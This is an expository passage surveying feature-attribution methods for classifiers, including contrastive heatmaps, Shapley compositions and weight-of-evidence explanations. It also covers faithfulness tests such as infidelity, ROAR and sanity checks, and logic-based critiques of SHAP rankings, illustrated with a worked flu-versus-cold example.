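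The contrast also makes little difference when one class dominates. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the blurring test on images whose second most likely class had a probability below 10%. When they kept only the supporting pixels, the top class's share was 98.1% with the heatmap for its logit and 97.9% with the contrastive one. Vision transformers are networks that cut an image into patches and mix information between them from the start. On these networks, most Grad-CAM heatmaps were nonsense with or without the contrast, but a method designed for vision transformers worked better. For a photograph to which the network gave about equal probabilities of being pad thai or a rice dish, this method highlighted noodles for one class and rice for the other.

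### One vector per feature

All the contrasts so far start from a chosen target class. The Shapley compositions of Noé and colleagues instead give each feature a list of numbers, one for each class. The method treats a set of class probabilities as a composition, a statistical term for quantities that matter only relative to one another, such as the proportions of minerals in a rock. It "adds" two compositions by multiplying them class by class and rescaling the result to sum to one. It computes ordinary Shapley values with this operation in place of addition.

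The arithmetic is easier to follow with logarithms. Take the logarithm of each class probability and subtract the average of these logarithms. Composition addition then becomes ordinary addition, and the patient's Shapley compositions are:

| Symptom | Flu | Cold | Allergy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 1.67 | −0.33 | −1.33 | 2.16 |
| Cough | 0.83 | 0.33 | −1.17 | 1.47 |
| Sneezing | −1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.63 |
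| Sum | 1.17 | 0.67 | −1.83 | |

Raising e to the power of each of the three sums and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives back 60.4%, 36.6% and 3.0%. Each row adds up to zero, because a feature can favour one class only at the expense of others. Subtracting the cold column from the flu column gives 2, 0.5 and −2, the contrast at the start of this section, and any other pair of classes can be compared the same way. Adding the same function to every logit doesn't change the attributions, because subtracting the average removes it.

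The length of a row (the square root of the sum of its squares) measures how far the symptom moves the whole set of probabilities. By this measure, sneezing matters more than cough. SHAP-KL, which also explains all the classes at once, ranked sneezing last and could not show which diagnoses sneezing supported. Noé and colleagues also use row lengths to explain a classifier of iris flowers. The rows for petal width and petal length had lengths of 1.27 and 1.02, against 0.36 and 0.28 for the sepal rows. Petal length moved the prediction towards the species *versicolor* and barely affected *virginica*.

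A single column is less useful. The flu column is exactly two thirds of the mean contrast, so allergy influences it as much as the cold does. With many classes, each column compares one class with an average made up mostly of classes that nobody is considering, so readers need to look at differences between columns.

Noé and colleagues present a theorem that Shapley compositions are the only attributions with linearity, symmetry and efficiency under the kind of addition they use. The theorem also needs the dummy axiom, because dividing the total change equally among the features satisfies those three conditions too. With that axiom added, the argument for ordinary Shapley values applies.

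The results are hard to read in practice when there are many classes. A flat plot can show three classes and a three-dimensional plot can show four, but with more classes a plot can show only part of the result. In an example with ten handwritten digits, Noé and colleagues plotted 0 against 6 on one axis and 1 against 7 and 8 on the other. The image being explained was a 2, which was not on the plot. Bar charts and line plots can include every class, but a network with 1,000 classes and an image with 60 superpixels would still require 60,000 numbers. The method also needs the computation involved in estimating Shapley values, and its current algorithm assumes that the features are independent.

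### Grouping the classes

Grouping the classes first can reduce the number of comparisons. Xie and colleagues do this with confusion clusters, sets of classes that a classifier tends to confuse. They run the classifier on its training images, record the most probable labels for each image, and group the labels that often appear together. Hare and wood rabbit end up in one cluster because they look alike, and computer mouse and keyboard in another because they often appear in the same photograph.

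To explain a new prediction, the method takes the most probable classes until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of five. For the patient, these would be flu and cold. The method then makes two rounds of heatmaps by subtraction. The first round contrasts each cluster with the other clusters. The second contrasts each class with the other classes in its cluster, within the area found in the first round.

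The top five classes for one photograph were cello (83.9%), acoustic guitar, banjo, violin and electric guitar. The first round assigned cello and violin to one side of the picture and the other three classes to the other side. The second round highlighted the bottom of the instrument's body for cello and the middle of the strings for violin. In the photograph for which GoogleNet gave similar probabilities to screwdriver and syringe, the method highlighted the handle for screwdriver and the shaft for syringe. Separate Grad-CAM heatmaps for these two classes had been nearly identical.

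Xie and colleagues evaluated the method on 10,000 photographs. They deleted each heatmap's strongest pixels first and tracked a contrastive score, the class's probability multiplied by one minus the probability of its rivals. A good heatmap should make this score fall quickly. They compared the two-stage method with separate heatmaps and with two one-stage versions, which contrast each class with all the other top classes at once. The table shows the scores for one network, ResNet50, alongside the results of a user study:

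| Heatmaps | Area under score × 1,000 (lower is better) | Drop in score × 100 (higher is better) | Experts' accuracy | Novices' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 5.18 | 8.19 | 45% | 40% |
| One stage, by subtraction | 4.65 | 8.35 | – | – |
| One stage, by multiplication | 4.96 | 7.01 | 57% | 51% |
| Two stages | 4.08 | 8.97 | 83% | 75% |

The drop includes a penalty for heatmaps that highlight a large area. The two-stage method scored best on both measures, for the other network and for Grad-CAM as well. However, the test suits the two-stage method because it always took a class's rivals from its own confusion cluster. The two-stage method contrasts exactly those classes, while the one-stage versions also contrast others. The underlying method also mattered. On this network, two-stage heatmaps had a drop of 4.89 when built from LIME and 8.97 when built from RISE, the method used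 for the table, which scores many randomly masked copies of the image.

The user study had 60 experts, who were postgraduates on a machine learning course, and 60 novices, who were first-year undergraduates with no experience of training such models. Xie and colleagues split each group at random into three, one for each kind of heatmap. Participants saw a photograph, two labels that the network confused and a heatmap for each label, and had to match the heatmaps with the labels. People given separate heatmaps did no better than chance, which was 50%. The two-stage heatmaps also made people more confident. Experts' average confidence rating was 3.6 out of 5 with two-stage heatmaps and 1.6 with separate ones, and novices' averages were 3.4 and 1.4.

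The result is strong evidence that people can tell the two-stage heatmaps apart, but weaker evidence that they understood the network. Xie and colleagues describe the study as forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output from its explanations, but the participants already had both labels. In one example, a heatmap highlighted a red cross, and anyone who knows what an ambulance looks like could match it to "ambulance" rather than "police van". Participants would do well with heatmaps that fit common knowledge, even if those heatmaps misrepresented the network. The study also left out the one-stage version that used subtraction, which had scored better than the one-stage version it tested.

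*CASE* (2025) presents another contrastive heatmap method, which takes its contrast from the competition between the logits instead of from learned clusters. It argues that relying on such clusters may make the two-stage method brittle.

### Ruling out classes in steps

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, explain a prediction by eliminating the alternatives in steps, much as doctors often reach a diagnosis. From research on how people explain things, they conclude that an explanation should be contrastive and exhaustive, meaning that it gives a reason for rejecting every alternative. With a hundred thousand possible diseases, a list of separate reasons would be too long to be useful, so their method rules out a group of classes at each step. It might first explain why a disease is viral and not bacterial, and then why it is flu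 and not another virus. If each step removes about half of the remaining classes, 1,000 classes take about ten steps.

Each step reports the weight of evidence, a quantity that statisticians have used since the nineteenth century. For evidence e and two hypotheses h and h′, it is

woe = ln [ P(e | h) / P(e | h′) ]

By Bayes' rule, adding the weight of evidence to the log-odds before seeing the evidence gives the log-odds afterwards. If a fever doubles the odds of flu, its weight of evidence is ln 2, or about 0.69, however common flu is, but the change in probability depends on how common flu is. Doubling the odds would raise a probability of 10% to about 18%. Attributions for a probability combine the strength of the evidence with how common the class is, whereas this method shows them separately.

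Suppose the patient's three possible diagnoses were equally common to begin with. The first step would rule out allergy in favour of flu or cold, with a total weight of evidence of 2.78. The second would choose flu over cold, with a total of only 0.50. Showing the steps separately shows that the model's prediction was confident at the first step and close to even at the second.

Dividing those totals among the symptoms is harder because it requires the probability of each symptom given each diagnosis, and most classifiers compute only the probability of each diagnosis given the symptoms. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate the missing probabilities by fitting a second model to the classifier's predictions, so errors in that model become errors in the explanation. The simplest version assumes that the features are independent within each class. If they are not, the credit each feature receives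 can depend on the order in which the method considers them, as it does for a single ordering in a Shapley calculation. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues acknowledge that the method is of limited use for images, where such probabilities are difficult to estimate.

Ten machine learning practitioners tried the method on a model that sorted news articles into six categories. Seven accurately answered questions about why the model had rejected certain categories, which they could not have answered precisely from a one-step explanation. One described the steps as a "story of how the prediction was made." Seven struggled with the idea of prior probabilities during the 40-minute tutorial, and two gave wrong answers after confusing negative evidence with negative feature values. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the success came from the steps.

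### Competition within a heatmap

Subtraction removes the evidence two classes share, which is a drawback for users who want to see all the evidence for a class. Class competition filters the heatmap instead. An early version appeared in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), which sets a pixel's score to zero when it loses to other classes' scores for that pixel, and approximately preserves sum completeness. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, presented at ICML 2026, Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025) argue that heatmaps highlight too much of the image because they are computed from single logits. Comparing attributions across several classes improved 18 attribution methods on seven network architectures, by up to a factor of two on common benchmarks.

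In the first version of *Now you see me!* (2025), the procedure makes a heatmap for each class in a chosen set, then applies a softmax at each pixel to find each class's share of the attribution there. A pixel stays in a class's heatmap only if that class's share is clearly above an equal split. Its new value is its original value multiplied by that share.

The main benchmark in that version combined four photographs into a grid and measured how much of the area highlighted in each object's heatmap was in the correct quarter. With guided backpropagation on ResNet50, that proportion rose from 25% to 83%. However, the classes compared were the four in the grid, so the method was given the picture's contents in advance. Gains were much smaller on ordinary photographs of several objects.

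Finding the right object is also different from finding the pixels the network used. In a test that restored pixels in order of importance and measured the network's confidence, Grad-CAM's score rose only from 0.73 to 0.74 on ResNet50 and fell from 0.54 to 0.51 on a vision transformer.

The example shows how competition differs from subtraction. The procedure, applied directly to the patient's logit attributions with the setting Walter and colleagues use, gives flu 2.00 for fever, 1.99 for cough and 0 for sneezing. Cough keeps nearly all its attribution because that setting turns flu's narrow lead over cold on this symptom (2 against 1.5) into a share of more than 99%. Sneezing, the main evidence for a cold, still does not appear in the explanation for flu, so a reader would have to look at the heatmap for cold as well.

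These alternatives have not replaced the older practice. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026), which proposes a new way to assign credit in images with distracting backgrounds, still explains the logit of one fixed class.

### Choosing the contrast

The answer to "why flu?" depends on which alternative flu is compared with. For the patient, cough contributes 0.5 to flu against cold but 2 to flu against allergy. *DiffCAM* (2025) gives a similar example with exam results. Compared with a reference group of students who passed, one student failed mainly because of a low reading score, while conventional heatmap methods would attribute the failure mainly to writing.

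Xie and colleagues found five ways of choosing the contrast in earlier work: all the other classes together, any single class, the runner-up, a class picked by the user, or the prediction of a smaller model. Automatic choices are convenient but may not match the user's question. A doctor worried about a rare and dangerous disease wants to know why the model did not predict it, even if its probability was too low to make it the runner-up or put it in the top five. The weighted contrast would include the disease but give it almost no weight. Letting the doctor choose the contrast solves this, provided the doctor thinks of the right alternative.

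When a prediction is wrong, the natural class to contrast it with is the correct one. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this comparison even when the model's confidence was very high, which is also when automatically chosen contrasts add least. The comparison requires knowing the correct class, and an explanation chosen with that knowledge can leak the label, so it suits debugging better than decisions about new cases.

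Showing every pair of classes soon becomes impractical, since five classes have ten pairs and 1,000 have 499,500. Most of these are redundant for logit differences, because the contrasts of every class with one reference class determine all the others, so five classes need only four attributions. For the patient, subtracting the contrast of flu with cold, (2, 0.5, −2), from the contrast of flu with allergy, (3, 2, −2), gives the contrast of cold with allergy, which is 1 for fever, 1.5 for cough and 0 for sneezing.

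## How faithfulness is tested

Both contrastive and single-class attributions can misrepresent a model, so both need checking. Unlike the three-symptom classifier, a trained network has no short formulas to check them against. Some researchers therefore build models whose important features they already know. Others alter the input and see whether the output changes as the attribution implies, or scramble the model and see whether the attribution changes too. Most of these tests use the score of one class, although a few, such as the contrastive score of Xie and colleagues, also account for competing classes.

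### Models with known answers

"Why Should I Trust You?" (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, tested it on two kinds of classifier that people can read directly, sparse logistic regression and decision trees. Both were trained on reviews of books and DVDs and limited to ten words per review. LIME then picked ten words for each review, and its picks included over 90% of the words the classifier had used, for both classifiers on both datasets. A simpler procedure that removed words one at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged.

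The test counted only whether a word was on the list, so LIME could have scored perfectly even if its weights had the wrong signs or sizes. It also used models that hardly needed an explanation. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, extended the idea to image networks by planting features in ordinary photographs. They took pairs of easily confused bird species, replaced the labels with random ones, and altered every image in the positive class, for example with a watermark or a blur. The birds no longer carried any information about the label, so an accurate network had to be using the alteration.

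Of 100 networks, 70 were more than 95% accurate. Attributions for these 70 should give nearly all their credit to the altered region, but none of the five methods tested did so consistently. SHAP came closest, putting an average of 69% of its credit in regions that covered 40% of the image, where random attribution would have put 40%. As networks learned to rely on a watermark, SHAP gave the watermark steadily more credit, but for other alterations the trend was weak or noisy. The methods were also often better at detecting a watermark than at detecting its absence, even though a missing watermark was the only basis for a negative prediction. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run in which developers train a model that has to use a known feature and check that their explanation method finds it.

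Planting features does not fully determine what a network learns. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network that reached 100% accuracy using only the planted objects at the edge of the image and ignoring those in the centre. With the coin flips, a network cannot ignore the altered region as a whole, but they do not show which pixels within it the network uses. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a network's weights by hand. Their main network counts the pixels of several colours and predicts the most common colour. Every coloured pixel matters equally, and because of the softmax, pixels of one colour count against all the others.

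Deep SHAP found the coloured pixels but often got their signs wrong, giving opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. It passed the test when Zhang and colleagues ignored signs and failed when they scored positive and negative credit separately. This fault is serious for anyone interested in competing classes, because the sign separates evidence for the prediction from evidence against it. LIME failed with one segmentation algorithm, passed a lenient threshold with another and passed a stricter threshold with a third. Integrated Gradients failed with the usual black baseline but passed when the baseline was the images' true background, a very dark grey. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-built network does not fully resemble a trained one, so failing this test is more informative than passing it.

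SHAP also had trouble predicting the direction of features' effects in a language model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to assign credit to 116 of the model's internal features, then altered each feature and measured the effect. The size of a feature's credit correlated with the size of its effect at 0.26 to 0.28, but the correlation for direction was not distinguishable from zero.

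### Predicting the effect of a change

When the right answer is unknown, an evaluator can treat an attribution as a set of predictions. If fever has a credit of 0.437, removing it should lower the flu probability by about that much. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned this into a formula:

infidelity = E[ (I · φ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ]

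Here s is the class score, φ the attribution and I a random change to the input x. The product I · φ is the drop in score that the attribution predicts, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them, so lower is better.

The evaluator has to choose the changes. The table scores four attributions of the patient's flu probability, once for removing a single symptom at a time and once for removing all three together:

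| Attribution | Infidelity × 1,000, one symptom removed | Infidelity × 1,000, all removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.2 | 0 |
| LIME (equal weights) | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 100 | 0 |

Removing all three symptoms at once tests only the sum of the attributions, so the equal shares get a perfect score even though they wrongly count sneezing as evidence for flu. Removing one symptom at a time reveals this error.

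Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known methods are each optimal for some choice of changes to the input. The gradient is optimal for very small changes to one feature at a time. When single features are removed, the optimal attribution gives each feature the effect of removing it alone. The Shapley value is optimal when groups of features are removed, weighted by the Shapley kernel. An evaluator's choice of changes can therefore determine, perhaps unintentionally, which method scores best.

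### Removing or keeping the top features

Many explanations are short lists without numbers. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for these in 2020, which Shanklin and colleagues write as follows for a list R of selected features:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Here s is the probability of the predicted class. A good list should be enough to support the prediction, so low sufficiency scores are better. The prediction should also suffer without the listed features, so high comprehensiveness scores are better. These are the scores for two possible lists for the patient:

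| Symptoms listed | Flu with only these | Sufficiency | Flu without these | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 91.8% | −0.315 | 6.3% | 0.540 |
| Fever and sneezing | 42.2% | 0.181 | 57.4% | 0.030 |

Fever and cough score much better on both measures, although on their own they overstate the probability of flu. Sufficiency has no penalty for raising the probability too far, so this overshoot improves their score. Comprehensiveness favours features whose removal lowers the predicted class's probability, whereas removing evidence for a competing class raises it. Both measures therefore favour lists that leave out the evidence for a cold. SHAP-KL's measure had favoured fever and sneezing instead.

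A deletion curve extends comprehensiveness to a whole ranking. The evaluator removes features from the most to the least important and plots the class score after each step. A steep early fall is a good result. An insertion curve starts from the baseline and adds features in the same order, and should rise quickly. For the patient, deleting fever, cough and sneezing in turn takes the flu probability from 60.4% to 15.4%, then to 6.3%, then back up to 33.3%, because sneezing was evidence against flu. The Shapley value, LIME and Integrated Gradients all rank the symptoms in this order, so their curves are identical even though they assign different values.

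Zhou and colleagues point out that deletion tests can also be misleading when features are redundant. If a model responds when either of two features is present, removing only one does not change the output, so that feature wrongly appears unimportant.

### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

Deleting features can also create unfamiliar inputs, as marginal removal does, so a fall in the score may not mean that the missing features were important. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Replacing a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour reduced an image network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from unfamiliar inputs rather than from lost information.

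Zhang and colleagues used their hand-built networks to measure how much unfamiliar inputs distort the rankings of attribution methods. One version of the network ignored unknown colours, and another responded to them unpredictably, as a trained network might. They ranked the methods by agreement with the known answer and compared this ranking with the one from each perturbation test. When the network ignored unknown colours, the rank correlation was 0.61 for deletion and 0.42 for insertion. When it responded unpredictably, the correlations fell to 0.47 and 0.02, so insertion was almost useless for identifying which method was right.

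Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the attribution ranks the informative pixels highest, accuracy should fall faster than it does after random removal. They first checked the idea on artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16, using the worst possible ranking, which put the uninformative features at the top. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it held steady until informative features were removed.

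ROAR requires a lot of computation. The full 2018 study needed 540 altered image datasets, and Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and level of removal. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation (a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network) and Integrated Gradients did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combined the attributions of several noisy copies of an image did much better. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on small photographs and found that removing up to 70% of the pixels that Deep SHAP or Integrated Gradients ranked highest did not reduce accuracy.

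These results may be weaker evidence about the attributions than they seem. The 2021 paper suggested that ROAR may favour smooth heatmaps, and smoothing the maps from the paper's own method brought their results level with those of the leading methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise reports a persistent bias towards blurry attributions. Yeh and colleagues suggest this is probably because removing scattered pixels loses little information, as the surrounding pixels still show most of it.

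Retraining also changes what is being tested, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Zhou and colleagues imagine a model that uses only one of two equally informative features. An attribution that credits that feature is correct, but if the feature is removed, a retrained model can use the other and be just as accurate. The correct attribution would then fail ROAR. ROAR measures how much information the top-ranked features hold that the others lack, which depends as much on the data as on the original model.

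Another option is to train the model on inputs with missing features from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of changes to within a set tolerance, and the changes must be of a kind used in training. The paper's language model, Steerling-8B, is trained to fill in masked words, so an evaluator can mask a word without creating an unfamiliar input. This avoids training a new model for every test, but it doesn't help with a classifier already trained without masks.

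### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a more basic check. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change an explanation of its behaviour. For example, the gradient of the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), which changes whenever the weights do. The paper randomized the weights all at once, progressively through the layers, and one layer at a time, and compared the heatmaps before and after. A companion test trains a second network on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity with rank correlation and two image-comparison scores, as described in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024).

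According to evidence collected by Sarpong and Commey, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients pass both tests, and guided backpropagation fails both. Its pictures of the object are crisp, but they stay much the same when the network has learned nothing. Sarpong and Commey list no results for LIME, KernelSHAP or TreeSHAP. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) reports that its Shapley-based method passed, as did every method it was compared with. LIME and KernelSHAP compute their attributions from the classifier's outputs alone, so a change in those outputs will normally change the explanation, and passing would be only weak evidence in their favour.

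Whether a method fails a randomization test depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used tasks in which each picture contained several objects but only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object on these tasks, and it passed because its maps for a random network looked different. If a picture contains a single object, maps from a trained and a random network may both show its outline. Sarpong and Commey treat the two randomization tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative.

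### Why the tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four features, all present, and a class score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three attributions compete, and the list for each consists of its two highest-ranked features:

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
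|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each measure. The first attribution exactly matches the drop in score from removing each feature alone, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 contribute little without the others. Keeping only those two leaves a score of 1, while keeping only features 2 and 3 leaves 7. Removing features 3 and 4 lowers the score the most, because it leaves only features 1 and 2. The measures disagree even though adding a feature never lowers the model's score.

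To explain such conflicts, Shanklin and colleagues split a test into three choices the evaluator makes: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results into one number. Infidelity, for instance, changes the input at random, penalizes the squared error in the predicted drop in the model's score, and averages the results. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Some check whether the attribution values match the changes in score. Others check whether the prediction depends on the listed features, or whether those features are enough to support it.

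They conclude that faithfulness is one requirement with parts left unspecified. A list of features can mean "the prediction needs these" or "these are enough for the prediction", and anyone designing a test has to choose one meaning. On this view, it is a mistake to look for a single correct measure, and evaluators should justify their choices by what the explanation is for. This account fits the example well, since all nine scores are exact, but it does not cover every disagreement. The insertion test became less accurate when Zhang and colleagues made their network unpredictable, although it was still meant to measure the same thing. ROAR also falls outside the three-part account, because it replaces the model.

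### The reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their account to US credit-refusal notices. The official interpretation of the rules requires the reasons in a notice to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and doesn't allow a principal reason to be left out. It doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed one, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The method groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors. It then uses Shapley values to divide among them the difference in the log-odds of default between the applicant and an approved reference profile. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

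The choice of reference affects the reasons, so an applicant may see a different list when compared with an outstanding borrower than when compared with someone who barely qualified. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains a refusal and should show the applicant where the application fell short of approval. One of the example methods in the official interpretation also compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's method allows such a reference, although its published illustration used a more favourable profile.

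How to treat joint effects is harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to credit history and 2 to credit use, so a notice that lists the two largest reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the full 4. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

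The standard measures also favor different pairs of factors in this case. Keeping only missed payments and inquiries preserves 5.5 of the total of 9.5, more than any other pair, so the pair in the bank's notice scores highest on sufficiency. Removing missed payments and credit use lowers the log-odds by 7, against 5.5 for the pair in the notice, so that pair scores higher on comprehensiveness. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would not solve the problem in general. If a lender applies a penalty when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking gives neither factor any weight. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a replacement rule, but they conclude that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking still has to justify it, because the notices are also meant to help people find errors and improve their applications.

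### Scores that depend on the class

Faithfulness scores can also differ between classes when the explanations are equally good. Fever and cough have the highest exact Shapley values for the patient's flu probability, and removing them gives a comprehensiveness of 0.540. For a cold, sneezing and cough have the highest exact values, and removing them lowers the probability from 36.6% to 11.4%, a comprehensiveness of 0.252. The scores differ because one class's probability can fall further than the other's.

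*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) found a more extreme case in a two-class dataset. It scored each attribution by how much the prediction degraded when the evaluator altered the features the attribution ranked highly. Scores for one class clustered around zero whatever the replacement values, while scores for the other varied widely. A network would behave like this if it predicted one class by default whenever it found no sign of the other, since removing features adds no evidence for the other class. An average over both classes would hide the difference and would depend on how many examples of each class the test contained.

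A follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), used artificial data in which the locations of the informative features were known. Simple differences between the classes, such as a stronger or longer signal in one class, were enough to produce the effect. It appeared in perturbation scores and even in scores based on the known locations.

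### Disagreement between methods

Explanation methods also disagree with one another, which Krishna, Han and colleagues called the disagreement problem. Sarpong and Commey report that this group compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) instead uses only SHAP and varies the model. It finds that models making the same predictions can get different attributions, and traces the difference to the type of model.

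Neither result proves that an explanation is unfaithful. Two models can reach the same answers in different ways, and faithful attributions should then differ. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between methods is evidence about the model only if the methods share a baseline, feature-removal rule and other settings. SHAP's lists for the patient's flu logit and flu probability differ completely on sneezing, and both are correct.

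Recent comparisons of LIME and SHAP have no consistent winner. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) deleted the five top-ranked features for six models that predict how goods travel. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) replaced top-ranked features with their averages and correlated the size of their credit with the change in score. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) ablated different numbers of features, and *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested rankings across sets of about equally accurate models. Higher is better in every row:

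| Test | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Freight: change in probabilities, percentage points | 18.3 | 16.3 |
| Network intrusion: correlation, neural networks | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Ablation of three features: fidelity, neural network | 0.839 | 0.984 |
| Equally accurate models: rank score, housing data | 0.626 | 0.711 |
| Equally accurate models: rank score, wine data | 0.290 | 0.313 |

SHAP and LIME both clearly beat chance in the freight study, where deleting five random features changed the probabilities by 4.7 points. Deleting SHAP's top five features also changed 22.5% of the predictions, compared with 17.8% for LIME's top five and 5.2% for five random features.

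The other results depend heavily on the model and the procedure. In the intrusion study's protocol-aware setting, which accounts for the rules of network traffic, SHAP's correlation for neural networks stayed at 0.62 while LIME's fell to −0.07. In the ablation study, LIME had a large lead on one neural network but led only 0.875 to 0.858 on a random forest. On a set of boosted trees, both methods scored about 0.62 whether the test ablated 3 features or 82, so the test could hardly distinguish a good ranking from a bad one.

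An explanation can even score higher because it explains something other than the original features. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared LIME with and without its default binning of numerical features. With binning, LIME's surrogate fitted the classifier's scores better (median R² of 0.620), but it explained the bins rather than the original values.

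## When the ranking of features misleads

Even exact Shapley values can rank features in a misleading order. João Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their co-authors have argued since 2023 that the flaw lies in the theory behind SHAP, not just in the software that estimates the values. They compare Shapley rankings with a logic-based definition of importance that involves no averaging.

### Sufficient sets and relevant features

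Suppose someone holds some of an input's features at their actual values and lets the others take any values at all. If the predicted class never changes, the held features are sufficient for the prediction. In symbols, a set of features S is sufficient at the input v if

x_S = v_S implies κ(x) = κ(v), for every possible input x

where κ(x) is the class that the model predicts for x. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, define an abductive explanation as a minimal sufficient set, one that stops being sufficient if it loses any of its features. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant if it belongs to none. An irrelevant feature also never belongs to a minimal set of features whose values someone could change to alter the prediction.

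This is stricter than the sufficiency score in the previous section, because the predicted class must stay the same for every combination of values of the other features, although its probability may change.

In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), Marques-Silva treats it as evident that a feature should get no importance if no selection method can pick it. The case against Shapley rankings depends on this premise.

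### An irrelevant feature in first place

One of Marques-Silva and Huang's examples is a classifier with four features, each on or off. It outputs class 1 if feature 1 is off and exactly one of the other three is on, and class 0 otherwise. The input to explain has all four features off, so its class is 0.

Holding features 2, 3 and 4 off guarantees class 0, since class 1 needs at least one of them to be on. All three are necessary for the guarantee, because with feature 1 off, turning on any one of them gives class 1. They form the only minimal sufficient set, so feature 1 is irrelevant.

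For the Shapley values, v(S) is the average output over all inputs that match the features in S, with all 16 inputs equally likely. Features 2, 3 and 4 play identical roles, so the average depends only on how many of them are known:

| Number of features 2–4 known to be off | Average output, feature 1 unknown | Average output, feature 1 known to be off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | +3/16 |
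| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, feature 1 is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so its Shapley value is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.172. The four Shapley values must add up to the change from 3/16 to 0, so the other three features total −0.359, or −0.120 each. Feature 1 therefore ranks first by absolute value, even though it is irrelevant.

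One defence of the Shapley values relies on their signs. The values explain the score for class 1, so the negative values support the predicted class, class 0, and feature 1's positive value opposes it. Feature 1 does count against class 0, since class 1 is possible only when feature 1 is off. A ranking by support for the predicted class would put feature 1 last. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because feature 1 plays no part in fixing the class or in changing it. They also find other classifiers in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one whose value has the same sign.

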